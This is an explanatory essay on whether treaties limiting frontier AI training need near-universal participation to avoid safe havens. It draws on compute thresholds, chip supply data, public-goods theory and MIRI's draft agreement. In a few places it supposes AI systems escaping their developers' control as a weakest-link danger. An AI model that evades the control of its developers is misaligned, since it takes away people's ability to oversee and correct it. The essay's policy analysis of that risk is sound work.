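# Do limits on frontier AI need near-universal participation to prevent safe havens?

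## What would be limited, and what is a safe haven?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in a handful of countries build them, and some researchers and campaigners want governments to limit that work by international agreement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council that people could use AI to make biological weapons and that AI systems could advance faster than their developers' ability to control them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

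An agreement binds only the states that accept it, so the restricted work could continue elsewhere. A place where it does is a safe haven. The dispute is over how many states would have to join before safe havens stopped mattering.

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the training of frontier models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in late November the UN Secretary-General was still asking member states to develop a framework within a year. President Trump says he and China's leader Xi Jinping agreed on "joint guardrails" that month, but no content has been published, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

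### How a frontier model is made and used

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a question or task. The weights are useless before training. During a training run, computers pass huge quantities of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs become useful.

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms (the code that sets the model's design and how it learns), computing power, or compute, and people who know how to combine the three. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat compute as the engine and data as the raw material. Compute comes from specialised chips descended from the graphics processors used for computer games. A large training run often needs thousands of these chips, wired together to work as one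 machine, in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Developers usually keep the chips close together because sending data between distant sites wastes time.

Training uses more compute than any other part of development. Developers then refine the model with smaller rounds of training and start using it. Running a finished model is called inference, and a developer can run many copies at once.

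A training run is expensive but only has to be paid for once, because it produces a file of weights that costs almost nothing to copy. Much of the argument about havens depends on this difference in cost. Anyone who holds the weights can run and modify the model, including a state or group that could never have trained it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and their models are called "open-weight". A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can do much the same things with it.

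### Why rules attach to compute

A regulator who wanted to slow frontier AI could in principle go after any of the inputs. Data, algorithms and finished models are poor targets, since people can share them without giving anything up and a copy crosses a border unnoticed. Chips are objects. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern:

- Large clusters are detectable, because they need so many chips and so much power.
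- A supplier can exclude a buyer from chips by not shipping them.
- Officials can count and check computing power.
- A few firms dominate several steps in making the chips, so there are few places to apply a control.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, and can be calculated by hand. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over 100 days, ten thousand such chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousand would perform a tenth of that, 3.5 × 10^24.

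A compute threshold is a point on this scale above which a rule applies. The rule might require the developer to report the run or get permission for it, or it might forbid the run. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the rule covers the run on ten thousand chips but not the run on a thousand. Thresholds are attractive because officials can apply them before a model exists, without guessing what it will be able to do.

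But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about, and the relation between the two changes over time. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means developers need less compute to reach a given capability. If efficiency improves tenfold in the example, the run on a thousand chips yields what the run on ten thousand used to yield, but it still sits below the line. Sastry and colleagues count this among the limits of their approach. They add that specialised models can be dangerous even with little compute, and that controls give people a reason to divert chips or build a separate supply.

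One response is to make the thresholds adjustable. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement under which a technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately where delay would be a security risk, with effect for 30 days unless a council objects. Another response is to define the thresholds by capability. A statement that 22 political leaders endorsed in September 2026 moves in this direction by asking UN members to explore an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross "defined capability thresholds". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement does not specify any.

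Proposals vary widely in how much they would forbid. Sastry and colleagues discuss modest measures, such as a registry of chips or mandatory reporting by companies that rent out computing power, and stronger ones, such as physical limits on how many chips can connect to each other. They disagree about which are desirable. At the strictest end, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for an international ban on developing AI that would be vastly more capable than humans and able to overpower a country's security institutions. MIRI's draft would have each member gather its chips into clusters that other members can check. It would also ban some research outright, because a cap on training alone would leave people free to look for ways around it.

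### Kinds of haven, and who would use them

A safe haven is a jurisdiction where an activity that the parties restrict can take place because the government has no rule against it or cannot enforce one. The government need not invite the activity or even know that it is happening in a rented data centre. Since proposals restrict different activities, a country can be a haven for one activity but not for another.

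A *training haven* is a place to carry out the large run itself. It is the most demanding kind of haven because the host needs many chips, power for them, and engineers who can keep the cluster working. A host with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long, so the 100-day run in the example would take almost three years. MIRI's team relies on this to argue that states without many advanced chips could not finish frontier runs in a reasonable time.

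A *research haven* is a place to work on methods. It would mainly need researchers, though some experiments would still require chips, far fewer than a frontier run. MIRI's team points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so even a handful who moved could make a large difference to a programme abroad. They would find ways to train with less compute, and once they published or shared these methods, every cluster outside the agreement would become more useful. At the extreme, such work could cancel the members' advantage in compute. The team thinks this would take a state with little compute many years, but gives no calculation.

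An *inference haven* is a place to run models that somebody else trained. The host needs the weights and enough chips for the number of copies it wants to run. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a handful of countries develop the advanced systems and chips, but that access to many of the models is hard to keep within borders. More actors could therefore violate limits on use than limits on training. One limit on use is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Amodei gives as an example of something all countries could support. A small group with a capable model and modest hardware could break it.

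Research, training and deployment can happen in different countries. Researchers might find a cheaper training method in one country, a company might use it to train a model in another, and the model might then run anywhere.

Who uses the haven also matters. In the simplest case, the host state is a government that never joined and decides to build what the members have forbidden themselves. It has broken no promise, and the members can only bargain with it, pressure it or try to stop it.

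A company that relocates, by contrast, starts out under the law of a member state and leaves because the rules cost it money or because it expects to earn a great deal by going further than they allow. Its home government keeps some hold over it through its staff, owners and assets. To use that hold, MIRI's draft would make it unlawful for people and firms from member states to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise enable banned research anywhere in the world. Governments already take an interest in where AI companies build, for reasons that may have nothing to do with safety. In November 2026, while promoting the construction of data centres at home, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build them outside the United States, WGCU reported.

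A state can also cheat abroad by signing the agreement, letting inspectors into its own data centres, and having the forbidden work done in a country that no inspector visits. It can send researchers there, or rent computing power over the internet without moving any chips. Such renting already happens. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Those restrictions are export controls, which one country imposes on another, so the renting that happens now breaks no pledge to limit training. But a state that had made such a pledge could use the same arrangement to evade it. Cheating abroad may also do more harm to an agreement for its size than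 other kinds of cheating, since each member that suspects it has to wonder about all the others.

### Two views, and two meanings of "near-universal"

On one view, limits need to bind only a handful of states. Frontier training needs chips, money and expertise, and those states control most of the supply. If they agree, they can stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders, refuse to rent them computing power, and watch for large clusters. The chips outsiders already own will wear out or become obsolete. A holdout could still try to train a frontier model, but the effort would be slow and conspicuous, giving members time to respond with sanctions or, ultimately, sabotage. MIRI's team wants the United States and China to join early, along with suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, and concludes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker".

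The opposing view holds that outsiders matter even when they are few and weak. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, one careless project anywhere is enough to cause it, and everyone else's restraint only delays it. Meanwhile, better methods shrink the cluster that such a project needs, chips spread through resale and smuggling, and data centres rent computing power to distant customers. Holdouts also put pressure on members, because firms inside the agreement lose business to firms outside and lobby their governments, and a government that expects a holdout to build advanced AI first has a reason to quit and race. Xinhua reported that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. MIRI's team sets out much of this case before answering it, and grants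 that a pause without global coverage cannot remove the risk entirely.

People in this argument often mean different things by "near-universal". It can mean nearly all states, or nearly all of the states able to carry out the dangerous activity. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI in 2021, which makes it near-universal in the first sense. But the United States was outside UNESCO at the time, and according to the Carnegie Endowment it had still not adopted the recommendation in early 2024, after rejoining. The statement of the 22 leaders likewise has signatories on several continents but lacks both the United States and China. An agreement between those two and a few chip suppliers would include only a small share of UN members, but it might cover most of the world's capacity for frontier training.

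Someone who says that a handful of states is enough is therefore usually asking for near-universal participation in the second sense, and assuming that few states are able to carry out the activity. The number of able states depends on the activity. Few could host a frontier training run, more could host useful research on methods, and a great many could run a model whose weights they had obtained. The number also changes over time. In the worked example, a state with a thousand chips could not do in 100 days what a state with ten thousand could, but after a tenfold gain in efficiency it can do that work with the same thousand chips.

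## When can a single outsider defeat a rule that everyone else keeps?

How much one capable state can weaken a rule by staying outside it depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A city's ban on burning coal still makes the air much cleaner if one household ignores it. But if one airport stops screening luggage, screening at every other airport protects far less, because a bomb can enter the system through the unscreened one. Limits on frontier AI could resemble either case, depending on the danger.

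Economists study such cases as public goods. A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. The usual problem is free riding. Because people benefit either way, each has a reason to let others provide the good.

### How contributions combine

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. The amount equals the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule and the largest under a best-shot rule. If three states contribute 0, 3 and 5 units of effort, the amount is 8 under the sum rule, 0 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule. A single state that contributes nothing can therefore deprive everyone of the good only under the weakest-link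 rule.

The economist Scott Barrett sorted international problems in the same way, and Anomaly's (2009) review of his book *Why Cooperate?* goes through the examples. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of countries' efforts, and Monaco emits too little to matter. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem because every country has to get rid of the disease. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful attempt by one capable country.

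A limit on training requires states to hold back, which seems rather different from vaccinating children or building a missile. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* has a longer list of classes, with a separate one for "mutual restraint" that includes bans on nuclear testing and on some biotechnology research. But bans in this class differ in how much harm a single breach does. One more nuclear test in the atmosphere adds some fallout to what earlier tests produced, while one release of an engineered virus could do most of the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

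Hirshleifer found that weakest-link problems suffer less from free riding than ordinary public goods problems, even though they sound like the hardest to solve. A state that does too little lowers the result for itself too, so it gains nothing by leaving the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on human subjects. The results strongly confirmed it, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot.

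This is encouraging only if everyone wants the good. In the two-person case that Hirshleifer (1985) redrew in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, both people end up with the amount that the less eager one would choose, however much the other wants. A government that thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated would choose very little. Other governments may want the good but be unable to contribute, which is why Barrett counts failed states among the possible weak links.

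Hirshleifer also gave a formula for cases between the sum and the weakest link:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here X is the amount everyone gets, the x's are the contributions ranked from smallest to largest, and the w's are weights that fall along the ranking. If every weight is 1, X is the sum of the contributions. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, X is the smallest contribution, which is the weakest-link case. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the three states above produce 0 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75. One more unit from the state that did nothing then adds four times as much as one more from the leader, but the leader's contribution still counts. Cornes (2007) calls these "weaker link" situations.

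### Which rule fits which danger

The risk that an AI system escapes its developers' control is the clearest candidate for the weakest-link rule. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) compares this problem to disease control, since unsafe development in one place could put everyone at risk.

The comparison with polio is limited because the virus can circulate in a country that has no laboratories, whereas few states could host a frontier training run. The weakest link is therefore the least careful of those few. Other countries might also be able to find and contain a lone uncontrolled system if they had better AI of their own. Their efforts would then affect the outcome, which would make this closer to a weaker-link problem. Nobody knows whether they would succeed, and members that had stopped training would have a smaller advantage over that system.

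One criminal group with a capable model might be enough to release a pathogen. Counting the states that signed is misleading, because the group can operate inside one of them. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a contest in which the defenders are as strong as their weakest member and the attackers as strong as their best. Only one attacker fights, and it need not be the one with the most to gain, since that one may leave the fighting to another. Defenders who watch only the most motivated groups can therefore miss the one that acts.

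Most crime is less extreme. Fraud run from one country adds to fraud run from others, so each government that cracks down helps somewhat, as under the sum rule. Defence can follow the best-shot rule, because a vaccine or software fix developed in one country can protect the rest.

A single outsider could restart a race between states if its AI were nearly as capable as the leader's, because it would have some chance of winning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that whether states have an incentive to join an agreement may be sensitive to the capability gap between the leading state and the next. States far behind both barely affect that gap, so they could not restart the race even if a hundred of them stayed out.

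**Local harms.** Biased software, privacy violations and unreliable infrastructure mostly hurt people where the system is used. Blomquist and colleagues point out that many safety problems appear first at the local level, and that national rules for nuclear power and aviation came before international ones. An outsider with lax rules mainly harms its own residents, and other states can protect theirs through domestic law. The exception is when a company relocates, which they call "regulatory flight", because it may keep serving customers in the country it left.

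Near-universal membership therefore matters most for an uncontrolled system and for the worst kinds of misuse, where one failure could be enough.

### The unilateralist's curse

The number of actors able to cause those dangers matters a great deal, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays, which cools the whole planet.

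No country in the story is selfish, and each estimates the effects honestly. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the most optimistic country decides for everyone. Adding countries makes the average estimate more reliable, but it also raises the highest estimate, which determines the outcome.

The mathematics is short. Let p be the chance that any one actor wrongly judges a harmful action to be worthwhile. The chance that it refrains is 1 − p. If n actors decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

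P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In one of the paper's cases, the action has a true value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then mistakenly judges the action worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with twenty the formula gives 97%.

The formula also works if the motives are bad. Then p is the chance that a government goes ahead for any reason, including profit or military advantage. Bostrom and colleagues' contribution is the point that good intentions alone don't remove the problem.

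National law doesn't remove it either. They observe that if everyone defers to national laws, the country with the most favorable view of the activity is the most likely to allow it. They suggest that the actors pool their information, vote, or each demand stronger evidence than they would if deciding alone. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year had agreed on guidelines.

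The curse can also affect the agreement itself. If a treaty takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it, any one of them can block it. If each of 190 states independently had a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse would be about 98%. This is a reason to let an agreement take effect before every state has ratified it, however many states eventually need to join.

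Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection to their own argument that much progress came from people who acted against the judgement of their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. For AI, the objection depends on whether the outsider's training run is harmful. The curse concerns only harmful actions, so it gives no reason for restraint to anyone who expects frontier training to do more good than harm.

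### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten capable states each have a 2% chance per year of carrying out dangerous training, and 180 other states each have a 0.01% chance. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817. The chance that all 180 refrain is 0.9999¹⁸⁰, or about 0.982. Multiplying the two gives 0.802, so the chance that at least one state carries out dangerous training is about 20% a year.

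Now suppose an agreement binds the ten and they obey it perfectly. The remaining risk comes only from the 180 outsiders and totals about 1.8%. But if each outsider's chance rises to 0.2%, perhaps because training to a given capability needs less compute over time, the total risk rises to about 30%.

| Chance per year for each outsider | No agreement | Ten capable states bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 19.8% | 1.8% |
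| 0.2% | 43.0% | 30.3% |

In the top row, a handful of states is nearly enough, but it matters a lot which states they are. If one of the ten stays out, the remaining risk doubles to 3.7%, because a single state with a 2% chance adds about as much risk as 200 states with a 0.01% chance each.

In the bottom row, each outsider is a tenth as likely to act as a capable state was, but there are eighteen times as many outsiders as there were capable states. The outsiders' combined risk matches that of the original ten states when each outsider has about a 0.11% chance of acting, so a change that would be hard to notice in any one country can change which group poses the greater risk.

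Binding the ten capable states still helps in the bottom row, where it lowers the yearly risk by 13 percentage points, compared with 18 in the top row. The gap between the rows grows much larger over ten years. If the chances stay the same throughout, binding those states cuts the risk of at least one dangerous run from 89% to 16% when outsiders are at 0.01%, but only from 99.6% to 97.3% when they are at 0.2%. In the second case, the agreement mostly delays a dangerous run rather than preventing one, though the delay may be valuable.

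It is optimistic to assume that all ten members obey perfectly. If each still had a 0.5% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat is 4.9%, more than the 1.8% risk from the 180 outsiders in the top row. Better inspection of members would then reduce the danger more than recruiting everyone else.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Multiplying the chances is correct only if states act independently, but governments read the same research and watch each other.

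Suppose the outsiders could do nothing dangerous until somebody published a much cheaper training method. There is a 5% chance of publication each year, and afterwards each of the 180 outsiders has a 4% chance of acting. Each state's overall chance is 5% × 4%, or 0.2%, as in the bottom row of the table. But nothing happens in 95 years out of 100, and in the other five somebody almost certainly acts, so the yearly risk is about 5%, not 30%. Keeping the method secret would then do far more good than persuading another fifty governments to sign.

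States also react to one another. If the first dangerous project frightens rivals into starting their own, the chance of at least one project doesn't change, but there may be many rushed projects instead of one. If the first project ends in a visible accident, the others may stop.

The agreement can also change the outsiders' odds. The example kept them at 0.01% after the ten had stopped, but companies and researchers leaving the ten would raise them, and refusing to sell chips to outsiders would lower them. Much of the disagreement between those who want to bind a handful of states and those who want to bind everyone is about which effect would be larger. The formula can't settle this because each outsider's chance is one of its inputs.

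### When a small group gains enough to act anyway

Even if binding a few states would make everyone safer, those states must be willing to be bound while others benefit without being bound. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described a "privileged group", in which at least one member gains so much from a public good that it would provide it alone. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, argued that in world politics, actors that are large relative to the whole group have more reason to supply such goods and to organise others to do so. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might act this way on AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests, but warn that uncoordinated decisions could still feed a race.

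The political scientist Duncan Snidal extended the idea to cases where no single state gains enough alone. A k-group is the smallest set of k states that all gain by cooperating even if no other state does. In an invented case, each state that holds back loses 3 units but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that holds back alone has a net loss of 2, and three that do so together break even. Four each gain 4 and lose 3, so k is four.

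The outsiders do better than the members, since they receive 4 and contribute nothing, but the four members are still better off than with no agreement. A group of exactly four is also somewhat stable, because if one member leaves and the rest give up, that member's gain drops from 1 to nothing. A fifth member would be more tempted to leave, because the other four would carry on without it.

How easily small groups manage this in practice is disputed. Some critics of the theory that international order needs a single dominant power argued that a small group could maintain it about as well. Gowa replied in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (online 2011) that these critics had overstated their case.

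In the case with four states, outsiders take a benefit without reducing anyone else's, but under a weakest-link rule they can destroy the benefit members hold back to secure. Suppose each of the ten capable states puts the damage from a dangerous run at 100 units and the loss from holding back for a year at 15. With outsiders at 0.01%, restraint by all ten lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, which is worth 18 units to each. Restraint by nine is worth 16, still more than the loss, but restraint by eight is worth only 14. So k is nine, and the group can tolerate one capable holdout but not two.

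With outsiders at 0.2%, restraint by all ten is worth about 13 units, less than they give up by holding back. The group therefore no longer has a reason to form, even though no outsider has trained anything yet.

The group would return to restraint if its members feared the outcome more. If each of the ten put the damage at 150 units, restraint would be worth 19 even with the riskier outsiders. A state's loss from restraint can also shrink, since part of that loss is the prize it gives up by not racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this choice for two rival states and finds a threshold beyond which the feared harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence outweighs the expected gain from racing, so a state can favour a moratorium out of self-interest. The threshold shifts with the capability gap between the two states.

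## Why might binding a handful of states be enough?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that ten states are capable of dangerous training. Supporters of a small agreement think the real number is lower. They argue that dangerous training takes a vast amount of compute, that few states have that much or can make the chips, and that few people know how to use them. If all of that is right, an agreement that binds those few states would cover every state capable of dangerous training.

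There is good evidence on who makes and holds chips, but little on people. The claim about compute depends heavily on where the threshold for "dangerous" is set.

### How much compute does dangerous training take?

The largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and hardware. The actual maximum is probably higher, since the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and developers disclose little about their newest runs.

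A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 145,000 chips for 100 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is the speed in the earlier example and a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's draft, prices 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the chips alone would cost $4.5 billion. A complete site costs more. Epoch puts the cost of the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or about $50,000 each.

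A newcomer would also need more than one run's worth of chips, because developers do many experiments to work out how to do a large run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such work rather than to final training runs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, though much of that will go to serving customers.

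These are the costs of working at the frontier, and dangerous training might not need the frontier. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training reaches dangerous capabilities, so they set their limits low. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. (Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22.)

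The table applies the same assumptions about speed and price to runs of different sizes.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s for 100 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 3 | $90,000 |
| MIRI's prohibition threshold | 10^24 | 290 | $9 million |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 1,450 | $45 million |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | $4.5 billion |

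The claim that dangerous training needs vast compute looks sound for runs like Grok 4's, but it fails at MIRI's prohibition threshold, because a mid-sized company could afford the $9 million of chips needed to reach it. A single breach at that scale would not be a disaster today, since anyone can already download gpt-oss-120B, which used five times the threshold's compute. MIRI's team wants the threshold set this low to allow for gains in algorithmic efficiency.

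The next advance also might not need many chips. Sastry and colleagues admit that they study deep learning, the compute-intensive approach behind current models, and that this biases them towards finding compute important. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would not be robust if a different approach that needs less compute succeeded.

### Who has the chips

In May 2025, Epoch AI located about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. The EU had less than 5%, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch's data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has newer figures, from October 2026, which put 72% of all AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% everywhere else. The lower figure for China doesn't show that its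 share fell, because the 2025 figures came from a list of known clusters and the later ones from customs and production records.

Customers can rent many clusters remotely, so a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They often build data centres abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so American law probably reaches more compute than is located in the United States. The ownership data leave out chips smuggled into China, so China has more compute than they show.

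The leading developers are in the same two countries. The five with the most compute are probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), all American or American-owned. Epoch's median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025 range from 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The writer Dror Poleg added up the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models and found that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it.

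China is a distant second. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle. Epoch worked out Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images, which is some evidence that large clusters are hard to hide, although Huawei had also disclosed information about the site.

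Binding the five leading developers instead of the states would not be enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that those five together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and videos or to serve cloud customers. A limit on the five developers alone would not stop the owners of this other compute from using some of it for training, but American law could reach most of it.

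### Who can make more

A state without enough chips has to buy them or make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips that provide over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. TSMC manufactures those chips, mostly in Taiwan, and also makes nearly all the leading chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD.

Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers depend on equipment suppliers. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the hardest machine to replace, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

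A newcomer would have to replace every one of these steps, because a shortage at any step holds up the rest. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, even for well-funded buyers who faced no export controls. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could therefore together cut off an outsider, and for some inputs one of the four could do it alone. A later section considers how well such controls replace membership.

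The main exception is Huawei, which makes AI chips through a separate chain because American controls restrict its access to TSMC. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The 1% figure reflects Epoch's expectation that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, making its output about a hundred times larger. Smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic memory supply would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

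The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It claims that even if the company increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. But it also warns that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. So the concentration is partly a result of export controls, and loosening them could quickly undo some of it.

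Huawei may matter to an agreement mainly because it is Chinese. If China joins, the agreement covers both chip supply chains. Otherwise, the members face a holdout that has its own chip industry, although a weak one.

Supporters of a small agreement also expect the chips that outsiders already own to lose their value. Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. But chips drop out of frontier training mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt. If the members stopped training larger models, the frontier would stop moving, and a chip that could do a dangerous run in 2026 could still do one in 2032 if it hadn't broken. Cutting off supply would limit how many chips outsiders have, but it wouldn't make the old ones harmless.

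### Who knows how to use them

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They propose that governments track these people through interviews and whistleblower programmes, which is feasible for a group this small.

Figures on where these people work are poor. A May issue of MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reports a count by The Economist, based on papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, in which China and the United States lead. Papers are an imperfect guide to who can run a huge cluster, since people mostly learn that skill at a company that has one. The job market offers indirect evidence that these people are scarce. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and personally delivered soup to some of them.

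The same episode shows that researchers will move for enough money. Skill is therefore a weaker barrier than hardware, since a determined government could hire some of the people who have it. A small group might also make an important advance without unusual hardware. Sastry and colleagues mention that the inventors of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

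### Few founders, full coverage

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would form an executive council, which could admit others later. A small council could change the agreement quickly when the technology changed. But Scher and colleagues don't think two states are enough in the end, and write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to work.

They support this with two rough estimates, based on a comparison of models by country from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would also catch up, "likely in a couple of years". Both estimates cover only the time needed to reach the current frontier, and they say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take.

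The estimate of a couple of years may be too short if the supplier states cut the outsider off, or too long if researchers from the halted projects go to work there. Either way, the estimate is a reason to doubt that a pact between only the US and China would last.

The team argues that the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else. Other governments would join because they came to understand the risks, because members offered them security and access to AI infrastructure, or because they feared sanctions. The coalition would suppress dangerous projects in any country that still refused, by force if necessary.

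This part of the argument is a forecast about politics, and chip statistics can't confirm it. It also assumes that the two governments are both very worried about superintelligence. The team acknowledges that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. If they were, other countries would find it hard to resist them, because the two have about 82% of the world's AI compute and most other countries depend on at least one of them for trade or defence. Governments that were only mildly worried would have much less reason to spend money and lose goodwill making others comply.

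The strongest case for binding a handful of states is about who has to agree first. It leaves open how many states must be covered later, and MIRI's team wants all of them covered.

### A small share of a large stock

Even with 82% of chips in the United States and China, many remain elsewhere. Companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 17.1 million. The 18% outside the two countries comes to about 3.6 million of Epoch's total. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take 145,000, less than 1% of that total.

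The total is also growing fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, and the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. When the total triples, the outsiders' share has to fall by two-thirds to keep their number of chips constant. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* doesn't project such a fall. It projects that in 2031 Europe will have around 5% of global compute and other countries outside the United States and China around 11%, which together is close to today's 18%. If the world's stock were only ten times larger by then, their 16% would amount to 32 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025.

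MIRI's team makes the same point when it explains why inspectors would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

These totals overstate what any one outsider could do. The 3.6 million chips are spread over many countries, and many are in countries that might well join. Most of the chips are already in use, and American companies own some of them. A large training run needs its chips in one place, so the more useful number is the largest cluster that a single non-member could assemble. That cluster would also have to keep growing to match the world's largest site, whose capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

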